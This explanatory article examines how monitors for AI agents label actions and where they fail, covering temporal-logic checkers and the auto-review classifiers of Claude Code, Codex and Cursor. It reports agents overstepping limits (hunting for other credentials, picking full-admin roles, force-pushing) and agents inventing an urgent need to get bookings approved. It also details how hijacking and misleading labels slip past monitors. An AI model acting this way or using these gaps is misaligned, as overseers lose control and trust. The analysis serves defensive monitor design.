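# How agents' actions can slip past monitors when they are reduced to event labels

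## How a monitor turns what an agent does into labels

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads what the tool returns, and chooses the next step until the task is finished. The tools may search a mailbox, run a command, edit a file or move money. Nobody can take back a sent email or a completed transfer, so many operators place a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor reads the record of what the agent does and allows, flags or blocks each step.

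Many monitors first turn each step of that raw record into a label, a symbol from a fixed list such as "payment" or "approval", and then check the labels rather than the record. Labels are easier to work with because free text varies endlessly, whereas a person can write rules for twenty labels and a computer can check those rules almost instantly. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) measured 0.16 milliseconds per tool call for a monitor of this kind, called ContrAgent, compared with roughly 50 to 500 milliseconds for alternatives that run a classifier or a language model. However, the monitor has no access to information the labels leave out, so it can miss harmful actions.

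### The parts

An action is one thing the agent does: a message, a command, or a tool call with its arguments (values such as an account number and an amount). The trace is the ordered record of messages, actions and tool results in a run. Some monitors watch only part of it. Xiao and colleagues track the tool calls because, they argue, an agent's reasoning has outside effects only through those calls. That is sensible, but it limits what the monitor covers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose *VIGIL* also monitors tool calls, acknowledge that it misses computation inside an opaque script, because that computation never appears as a call.

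The labeller is whatever assigns the labels. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a very crude one for most of its tests, which marks a tool as financial if its name contains any of thirteen strings, including "transfer" and "payment". A labeller can also be a language model. In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a model reads the free text that a tool returns and assigns at most one label from a small vocabulary. Trained classifiers, unit tests and human feedback can also assign labels. Labels can describe things other than the kind of action. ContrAgent's list includes whether an argument matches a pattern, whether the caller holds a permission, and how many times a tool has run.

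A rule, finally, is a condition on labels and their order, which engineers often write in a formal language built for statements about time.

### The labelling function

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give a clean definition. Write a run as a sequence of pairs $(i_1,o_1),\ldots,(i_t,o_t)$, where $i$ is what the agent received at a step and $o$ is what it produced. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the list of labels. The labelling function is then

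$$L : (I \times O)^+ \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$$

Here $I$ and $O$ are the possible inputs and outputs, the plus sign means "any non-empty sequence of", and $2^{\mathcal{P}}$ is the set of all subsets of $\mathcal{P}$. $L$ takes the history so far and returns the set of labels that are now true, which may contain several labels or none.

The labeller uses the whole history because the last step, though often enough, does not always determine the label. A call to a bank's transfer tool is a payment whatever came before it. But a reply of "yes" is an approval only if somebody has just asked for one, and it approves a particular invoice only if the question named that invoice. Alamdari and colleagues make the general point that a single output of a language model may contain only part of the information the labeller needs.

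Long runs make this worse, because agent software often replaces older history with a summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested how this affects payments. A user gave the agent a landlord's account number, and the agent then read a notice that stated a different one as plain data. The software compressed the history into a summary that kept both account numbers but not who had supplied each. The user then asked the agent to pay this month's rent. When a model derived the payment permissions from the summary, they covered the account in the notice in 290 of 320 cases, but they never did when it derived them from the user's own words.

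### An invoice, its labels and the verdict

For example, an office assistant might pay invoices under a single rule that every payment needs an earlier approval. Its monitor uses three labels, "invoice", "approval" and "payment".

| Step | Raw trace | Labels now true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads an email from a stationery supplier containing invoice 204, for €1,200 | invoice | undecided |
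| 2 | The agent asks the office manager whether to pay invoice 204 | none | undecided |
| 3 | The manager replies and approves invoice 204 | approval | satisfied |
| 4 | The agent calls the bank's transfer tool: €1,200 to the supplier's account | payment | satisfied; the transfer goes ahead |

The verdicts follow the scheme of Alamdari and colleagues. "Violated" means that no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, "satisfied" means that no continuation can break it, and everything else is undecided. Without step 3, step 4 still produces the label "payment", but no approval precedes it, so the verdict is "violated". A monitor that checks calls before they run would block the transfer.

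The third column leaves out most of the trace, including the supplier, the amount, the account number and the manager's wording. The rule is marked "satisfied" at step 3, but read literally it requires only *some* earlier approval, so the manager's one reply clears every payment the assistant makes for the rest of the run, including invoice 205. Anand and colleagues deal with the same problem in travel booking by tying each label to its item, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

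### Where the labels fall short

The loose approval is one case of a broader weakness, which is that **different acts share one label**. A transfer to the supplier and a transfer to a stranger are both labelled "payment". Kekatos and colleagues describe two such runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that an agent reads. Both runs make the same three calls: read the inbox, fetch past transactions, and send money. In the legitimate run the money goes to a supplier whose account appears in the transaction history, while in the hijacked run it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. If the labels record only the kind of call, both runs get the same labels, so no rule over those labels can allow one and block the other.

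Finer labels let a monitor catch more violations. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a refund policy that requires approval and caps the amount at $42. Their monitor stops a $50 refund even after approval, which it could not do if the label were only "refund". But finer labels have limits. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 18% led to tool calls whose arguments were legitimate in themselves. The other 82% involved no malicious tool call, for instance because the attack took place in the agent's written reply.

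The converse weakness is that **one act gets different labels depending on how it is expressed**. If the assistant makes one payment through the bank's transfer tool and another through the accounting package's "settle" function, a labeller that recognises only the first tool records one payment instead of two. *SecureGARD* (2026), a proposal for governing tool use, does not write rules over tool interfaces because tools with different names and formats can carry out equivalent operations, so such rules do not transfer between environments. In Li and colleagues' setting, the same file read can arrive as a shell command, a tool call or one field of a larger request, and *VIGIL* converts these to a common event type before it applies any rule.

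Assigning these labels reliably is hard. Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand to test their keyword labeller. Of the labels it assigned, 90% were right, and it found 84% of the labels it should have found. It missed two of the nine financial tools and two of the six that send data out. Tool names are presumably the easy case, since developers choose them to describe what the tool does.

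Sometimes every label is accurate, but the **harm lies in a combination of actions that no single label describes**. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a case similar to the invoice assistant's. A user gives an agent the job of reconciling invoices from suppliers and says that the outside auditor should receive only the totals. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The user permits the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The problem is where the file's contents came from, which is a matter of provenance (the record of a piece of data's origin). Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local violation, which is evident from the call and its arguments.

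People also miss unsafe requests, though more context helps. In a study of 80 volunteers, those who saw only a short description of the pending action approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, some local and some cumulative. Those who also saw the exact arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log approved 39, about a third.

Labels can also fail to show that an agent skipped a step. Li and colleagues examine a recorded run of a driving-vision pipeline in which each call looks fine in isolation, but the agent estimates the camera's motion and feeds the estimate into the next tool without validating it.

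### When a label appears that should not

A missing "payment" label hides a violation because the rule has nothing to catch. A spurious label can also hide one, if it is the label the rule requires. Suppose the manager asks whether invoice 204 *could* go out this week, or says it will be fine once someone has checked the amount. If the labeller reads either remark as an approval, the next payment passes. Agents make this mistake themselves, and a labeller reading the same words can make it too. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, has a category for treating a feasibility question, a request for a draft or a conditional statement as authorisation to act.

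Kekatos and colleagues ran into a more mundane version of this problem, without anyone trying to fool the monitor. Their keyword list for approvals originally included "ack", to catch acknowledgements. Because those letters also occur in "Slack", the name of an office chat service, the monitor counted 595 calls that invited or removed Slack users as approvals, and each one suppressed every later alarm in its run. Fixing the keyword raised detection of successful attacks in the Slack part of AgentDojo from 40.3% to 63.9%.

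One response is to make accidental approval difficult. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) accepts only an exact confirmation of one displayed action as approval and returns any other text to ordinary conversation. A changed action needs a new confirmation, and each confirmation covers one execution. This works only when a person is available to confirm.

### Two error rates

A monitor's false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags or blocks. Studies often count whole runs instead of single actions. Kekatos and colleagues did this when they tested five rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval" on AgentDojo's recordings. At least one rule fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, so the false-negative rate was 29.9%. At least one fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs, a false-positive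 rate of 29.3%.

Neither rate means much without the other, since a monitor that blocks everything has no false negatives. The rules came close to this on the banking tasks, where they caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of harmless runs. Much of the problem comes from the recordings. An AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user never has a chance to approve an action and the rules end up flagging every risky one. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose agents must ask before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain explicit permission before the change. An invoice assistant whose manager answers email is more like the τ-bench agents.

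### What counts as evasion

Evasion, as used here, includes unintentional cases. A person may deliberately misuse an agent, an outsider may hijack one with text planted in an email or a web page, or the agent may take a path that the labels do not cover, with no adversary involved. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that takes an ambiguous instruction as a request to pay overdue tickets automatically, an assumption the user never stated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, argues that the security requirements are the same whether a prohibited action comes from outside manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives. This seems right for a monitor that reads labels, because a label such as "payment" does not record the motive for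 the action.

### Four views and four questions

Researchers disagree about what to do, though some of their views are compatible. Some would build better classifiers. Alamdari and colleagues would have language models assign the labels and formal rules produce the verdict, but their proof that the verdicts are correct assumes that the labeller makes no mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as untrusted and limiting what its actions can do, however those actions are labelled. A more pessimistic view, based on proofs about what labels can distinguish, is that no monitor outside the agent can be complete.

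Which of them looks best depends largely on whether rewording or disguise still defeats labelling, whether a monitor can detect harm split into harmless steps, how many false alarms are acceptable, and whether agents find the gaps without being told to.

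## The case for better classifiers

Some of the failures described above come from crude classifiers, such as the keyword matcher that treated "Slack" as an approval. The obvious remedy is to use a language model, which can read the whole command, its arguments and the user's request, and estimate what the command would do. On this view, the gap between actions and labels is a classification error that developers can measure and reduce.

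Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. Someone asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A monitor using a short list of labels would probably record both this role and a read-only one as "access granted". A second language model, which reviews the agent's actions before they run, caught the mismatch between the role and the request.

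This reviewer is the core of auto mode, a feature Anthropic introduced in March 2026. OpenAI and Cursor, a company whose code editor includes an agent, have built similar reviewers. Each one is both labeller and monitor, because the label it assigns is "allow" or "block".

### The person who clicks "approve"

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. But many users had stopped reviewing requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them.

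To test reviewing directly, Anthropic then hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

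Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, so a person clicking by habit adds almost nothing to the classifier.

The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. People can also do much better than this, as the best-informed volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They seem to pay attention when a request is worth reading, but dozens of small requests a day make them less attentive.

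Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not a random sample.

### From tool call to verdict

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, pursuing the user's goal by steps the user would not accept. It may make an honest mistake, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy. Planted text may hijack it (prompt injection). Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic said in March it did not see in practice. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes because its internal incident log holds examples of both. In one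 incident, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

An action goes through up to four steps in the March design:

1. A fixed list allows tools that cannot change anything, such as reading files and searching text. Users can add permissions of their own, but auto mode suspends the very broad ones, such as permission to run any shell command.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without review, since the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
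3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Its fast stage produces a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the fast stage flags the action, the same model gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully first. The answer from this reasoning stage is final.

The split saves money because most actions never reach the reasoning stage. The fast stage can also flag more actions, since the reasoning stage can clear its false alarms.

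The classifier's instructions originally had more than twenty block rules in four groups. One group covers destroying data or sending it outside, and another covers weakening security, for example by switching off logs. A third, on trust boundaries, covers acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an unknown source. The last covers skipping review or disturbing other people's work. The classifier checks an action against these rules, then a short list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. Anthropic's current documentation lists more than forty kinds of blocked action.

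The instructions tell the classifier to judge an action by its real impact rather than its surface text. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge what the script does. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier should treat the chain as one action. This addresses the problem that the same act can get different labels depending on how it is written. Permission rules that match a command's opening words still have that problem, and Anthropic's configuration guide warns that they miss the same command written another way.

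After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the refusal as a tool result, with instructions to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, an unattended run stopped at that point because nobody was there to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, an unattended run now continues, although the action stays blocked. This change seems a real loss, because the limit was there to stop an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want.

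### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code strips out the agent's prose and the results that tools return.

Removing the agent's prose keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action. For example, the agent might write that the user implicitly approved a deletion, and the classifier might believe it. Web pages, files and emails enter the trace as tool results, so stripping those results keeps out any instructions planted in them. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs tool results. If instructions in a file lead the agent to post secrets to an outside address, the call itself shows the secrets being sent to an address the user never mentioned.

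Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the least but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Claude Code removes tool results from the classifier's input, so the classifier cannot see where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got the job's identifier from a query or made it up. The invoice assistant would have the same problem. Suppose the manager says only "pay the stationery invoice", and the agent transfers €1,200. The account number may come from the supplier's records or from a hijacker's email, but the classifier receives identical text in both cases. A more capable model would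 not help, because the text that differs is in the removed tool results.

Since March, Anthropic has had its own software look up some of the missing facts. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the state of the project and passes the result to the classifier. Another check determines whether code is about to go to a public, private or trusted destination. Operators can also add their own notes to a tool's result. If a bulk deletion names its target only indirectly and the classifier cannot tell what would be deleted, it blocks the command until the agent writes out the exact location or the user names it.

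The agent still reads tool results, so a separate program scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempted hijack. An attacker has to get past this scan and also steer the agent into a call the classifier accepts.

Monitors can also misread actions when an agent delegates part of a task to a subagent. The first agent's instructions appear where a user's message normally would, so everything in them looks authorised, including steps the first agent invented. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handover, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison. It also checks the subagent's record when the work comes back, in case planted text hijacked the subagent.

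### The error rates

Anthropic published results for three test sets in March. The first holds 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second holds 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third holds 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
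| 10,000 real tool calls | false positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | false negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | false negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about twenty and lets more harm through. This follows from the design. The reasoning stage handles only actions that the fast stage has flagged, so it can release a dangerous action but can never catch one that the fast stage missed. If $m$ is the fast stage's false-negative rate and $c$ is the share of correctly flagged actions that the reasoning stage releases, the combined false-negative rate is

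$$m + (1-m)\,c$$

For the overeager actions, $m$ is 0.066 and the total is 0.17, so $c$ is about 0.11. The reasoning stage therefore released roughly one in nine of the dangerous actions that reached it, along with about 95% of the harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare dangerous actions are, which is covered later in the discussion of false alarms.

The 17% miss rate is the most important figure in the table and also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed, so if people tend to overlook the same actions as the classifier, the true rate is higher.

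There is some evidence that the errors can be reduced. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. In one case, the user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites a project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action.

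This is the same spurious "approval" label, but from a system that interprets text far better than a keyword list does. The instructions already covered this error, stating that a request to clean up branches (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and that "can we fix this?" is a question. Anthropic tried further changes to the wording and found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

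I expect this error to persist longer than most of the others, because the right answer depends on how broadly the speaker meant a vague remark to apply, and the text may not make that clear.

 

Anthropic has responded by requiring more explicit consent. Under the current documentation, a user's message must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval, and no approval in conversation can override a rule that Anthropic or an administrator has marked as absolute, such as the one against sending data outside. The August experiment is weak evidence on whether this worked, because its planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the misses in March depended on what a user had agreed to.

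If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent believes some condition has been met. But the ban can disappear when Claude Code compresses a long history into a summary, because the classifier rereads it from the transcript at every check and Claude Code does not store it as a rule. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

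### OpenAI's and Cursor's reviewers

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses its commands can reach. Its reviewer handles only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer path in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

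OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice about what the reviewer reads. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks. In the invoice example, such a reviewer could at least see where the account number came from. But it is also exposed to the agent's explanations and to planted text, both of which Anthropic removes.

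The published results do not settle which choice is better. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three attack categories. The false-negative rate for overeager actions was therefore 9.7%, lower than Anthropic's 17%, but Anthropic's cases were real, unlike OpenAI's. The catch rate for prompt injections drops to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases were not serious.

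Cursor uses a smaller model as its classifier and lets it open and search files in the project before it decides. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier needs this access because a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. They tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from about twelve hours of internal work, plus synthetic dangerous cases. They also ran cases repeatedly, and if the classifier allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, they took this as a sign that the policy was unclear and tightened it. Repeated runs are useful because a single error rate doesn't show whether verdicts change from one run to the next.

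Gomes and McPeak report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. These figures measure inconvenience and don't include a false-negative rate, so readers cannot compare Cursor's reviewer with the other two on safety.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | read-only tools, edits inside the project, actions that narrow user permissions cover | actions that the sandbox permits | calls on the user's allowlist, shell commands that can run in the sandbox |
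| Tool results | removed, apart from selected facts | relevant ones included | the classifier can read project files itself |
| After repeated refusals | asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | interrupts the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | the agent can try another way or ask the user |

All three companies give the agent a reason after a refusal. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, since the agent can often finish the job another way.

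### Now the default, with limits

Auto mode has quickly become the normal way of working. Anthropic announced it as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. Anthropic's documentation now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions of Claude Code, on every plan and provider, except for organisations that use its health-privacy configuration. Unattended runs start in manual mode unless the operator chooses otherwise. The default classifier has also changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, Cursor made its own reviewer the recommended default in May.

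Anthropic is fairly frank about auto mode's limits. In March, it called the feature a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permissions, but arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully. It also said auto mode was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August, Anthropic compared auto mode favourably with manual approval, but still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

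Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn against treating Auto-review as a security guarantee, and report that testers misled it into approving some commands. They say it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or act within the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed. Cursor's forum announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, describes the feature as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and recommends an allowlist and personal approval for users who want strict control.

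For actions that must never run, Anthropic tells administrators to write a deny rule, which blocks the action before the classifier receives it.

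## The case for letting models label and formal rules judge

A deny rule is exact because it depends only on the action about to run. Many rules also depend on what came before, such as the invoice assistant's rule that every payment needs an earlier approval. Auto mode uses a language model to judge rules like this, and most of the model's misses came from misreading the user's consent. Alamdari and colleagues instead use a language model only to recognise events, such as "invoice", "approval" and "payment", and a short program to decide whether their order breaks a rule.

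Language models are good at finding an approval in a loosely worded email, and programs are good at tracking twenty conditions over hundreds of steps. Programs also give the same verdict every time and can identify the step that caused it. But they treat every label as true, so one wrong label can produce a wrong verdict.

### The invoice rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with extra operators for statements about time. The invoice assistant needs three of them:

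- $\Box$, "always": the statement holds now and at every later step.
- $\Diamond$, "eventually": the statement holds now or at some later step.
- $\blacklozenge$, "once in the past": the statement holds now or held at some earlier step.

The approval rule is then

$$\Box(\text{payment} \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{approval})$$

At every step, if the label "payment" is true, the label "approval" must be true at that step or an earlier one. A company might also want every invoice paid in the end:

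$$\Box(\text{invoice} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{payment})$$

A monitor can catch a breach of the approval rule when the payment is made, but not a breach of the duty to pay while the run continues, because the payment might still come. Anand and colleagues' system, MENTOR, handles this by treating the end of the task as an action. The agent must call a tool named "done", and MENTOR refuses that call while a duty is unmet, up to a preset number of calls.

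### Rewriting the rule after each step

Alamdari and colleagues' monitor is called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). Its logic looks only forwards, so it has no "once in the past". The approval rule has an equivalent forward-looking form, though, which uses an operator called "weak until":

$$N = (\neg\text{payment})\ \mathcal{W}\ \text{approval}$$

This means that no payment happens before the first approval, and none happens at all if no approval ever comes.

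TRAC checks such a formula by progression. After each step it puts the step's labels into the formula and simplifies. The result is the condition that the rest of the run must meet, so the monitor can keep this leftover formula and discard its record of earlier labels. A label becomes True if it holds at the step and False if it does not. For the operators, the rewriting rules are

$$\text{prg}(\Box\varphi) = \text{prg}(\varphi) \wedge \Box\varphi$$

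$$\text{prg}(\Diamond\varphi) = \text{prg}(\varphi) \vee \Diamond\varphi$$

$$\text{prg}(\varphi\,\mathcal{W}\,\psi) = \text{prg}(\psi) \vee \big(\text{prg}(\varphi) \wedge (\varphi\,\mathcal{W}\,\psi)\big)$$

"Always", for example, splits into a check on the present step and the same demand on everything after it. Write $D$ for the duty to pay every invoice. The four steps of the invoice run then go as follows:

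| Step | Labels | What remains of the approval rule | What remains of the duty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invoice arrives | invoice | $N$ | $\Diamond\,\text{payment} \wedge D$ |
| 2. Assistant asks the manager | none | $N$ | $\Diamond\,\text{payment} \wedge D$ |
| 3. Manager approves | approval | True | $\Diamond\,\text{payment} \wedge D$ |
| 4. Assistant pays | payment | True | $D$ |

If step 3 never happens, the approval rule is still $N$ when the payment arrives. "Approval" and "no payment" are then both False, so the whole formula becomes False and TRAC reports a violation. The last column has a flaw because neither label includes an invoice number. If invoice 205 had arrived before step 4, the single payment would have fulfilled both duties.

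Once the approval rule has become True, basic TRAC has nothing left to check. Alamdari and colleagues therefore add a version that restores the original rule after each final verdict, partly because a labelling error would otherwise settle the matter for the rest of the run. Used carelessly, this reset causes false alarms. The approval at step 3 would satisfy the rule, the reset would restore it, and the legitimate payment at step 4 would then count as unapproved. A safer rule demands a fresh approval after each payment:

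$$N \wedge \Box(\text{payment} \rightarrow \bigcirc N)$$

Here $\bigcirc$ means "from the next step". The rule works for only one invoice at a time. If the manager approves invoices 204 and 205 together and the assistant then pays both, the second payment breaks the rule. The proper fix is a label that names the invoice.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts are sound if the labeller never assigns a false label or omits a relevant one. A verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" then stands, whatever the agent does later. The proof rests on an established result about progression, but it is doubtful that a labeller can meet the condition. Even perfect labels would not help with harm that they cannot distinguish from harmless behaviour.

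Although TRAC is sound, it may reach a verdict later than it could. Suppose a rule combines "a payment must eventually happen" with "no payment may ever happen". No run can satisfy both, but progression leaves the formula unchanged until a payment occurs, so TRAC keeps reporting "undecided" until then. Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier work that found such cases rare in real specifications.

### Small labellers against large judges

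To test the division of labour, Alamdari and colleagues had language-model agents deliver packages by truck, cook a meal and carry out a simple science experiment in text-based environments. The agents had to follow rules about order, such as delivering one package before another. Several monitors checked the logs for violations. Some were language models judging alone, with or without worked examples, and others used TRAC with a language model as the labeller.

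TRAC scored highest in all three environments on F1, a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. Even small labelling models combined with TRAC beat the largest models judging alone. Giving some judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their scores, because they still misjudged the order of events. This is the study's best evidence for having a program check the order.

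The labellers' accuracy varied more by environment than by model. Qwen-7B, a small open model, assigned 98% of labels correctly in the science task, 87% in the kitchen and 77% in the truck task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model, reached 99%, 99% and 78%. The one-point difference in the truck task suggests that the remaining errors there come from the logs or the label definitions, and that a bigger model would not remove them.

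The comparison favours TRAC somewhat, because the correct answers came from TRAC's own logic applied to perfect labels. A judge that interpreted an English rule in another reasonable way lost points. The judges were also much weaker than today's models.

Alamdari and colleagues avoided some of these problems with a more controlled experiment. They generated lists of random events and asked models whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. Frontier models stayed accurate even as the gap grew to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy fell when the rule became a tree of 16 alternative sequences, or when they had to check up to 20 such rules at once.

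A strong model could therefore probably check the invoice rule by itself. The logic matters more when there are many rules or the rules are complicated. The experiment also gave the models no tools, whereas a current model could write and run a small checking program, which would divide the work in the same way.

TRAC can also try to prevent violations. One version samples what the agent might do over the next three steps and intervenes if a violation looks likely. It may remind the agent of the leftover rule, choose the best of five candidate outputs, or switch to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules. For every agent and environment tested, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

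### From free text to labels

TRAC's theorem assumes a labelling function. MENTOR shows in more detail how a language model can supply one. Its rules, such as those on booking business trips, come from a company manual, and its labeller works at two points in a run.

Before the agent's first tool call, the labeller turns the user's request into a structured record. The rules specify which fields to fill in and how to find them in the text. A request for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago becomes a travel request with an origin, a destination, the class "business" and the value "false" for urgency, because the user mentioned no urgent reason. The labeller later does the same for free text that tools return. A reply giving a distance of 700 km gets the label "at least 500 km", so the manual's ban on short flights does not apply.

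Ordinary code, not the labeller, decides whether a booking is allowed. It applies rules to the structured fields, including rules about a call's arguments. In the example, the manual allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat, so MENTOR blocks the business-class booking and suggests economy.

MENTOR takes the urgency value from the user's request, not from the agent's later claim. This matters because in Anand and colleagues' experiments, when the booking tool rejected business class and mentioned that an urgent need was required, unprotected agents often invented one. In the one run where an agent protected by MENTOR still made up a reason, MENTOR blocked the call.

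MENTOR improved compliance for most agents. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in all five runs on 34% of airline tasks without MENTOR and on 61% with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained much less on retail tasks, from 23% to 26%.

Anand and colleagues then swapped the labeller and left the rest of the system unchanged. In a domain called Sneaky Sasquatch, they measured how often an agent would succeed in three runs out of three:

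| Labeller | Agent: Qwen3 | Agent: Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's labels | 68% | 60% |
| Five open models without fine-tuning | 2–7% | 5–9% |

Without MENTOR, the same agents met a harder standard, succeeding in all five runs on 33% and 23% of tasks. A poor labeller therefore made the agents much less reliable than having no monitor, presumably because the exact logic kept enforcing conditions that did not match the task. On retail tasks, the choice of labeller hardly mattered, with results between 25% and 44%. An operator can't assume that a labeller that works in one domain will work in another.

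The rules can be wrong too, and a program that applies a wrong rule exactly still gives wrong verdicts. In MENTOR, one language model translates the manual into logic and a second writes test runs, and the two revise their work until the rules and the tests agree. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement does not prove the translation correct. When they replaced Claude Opus 5 with a Claude Sonnet model for this job, the Qwen3 agent's score in one domain fell from 64% to 34%.

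### How one wrong label spreads

A labeller can be right about nearly every event and still leave a monitor with a high false-negative rate. Suppose a hijacked invoice assistant makes one payment without approval, after 20 other events. The labeller recognises the payment with probability 0.9, and each of the other events has a 1% chance of being misread as an approval. The monitor catches the payment only if the labeller recognises it and makes none of the 20 possible mistakes. If the errors are independent, the probability is

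$$0.9 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 0.74$$

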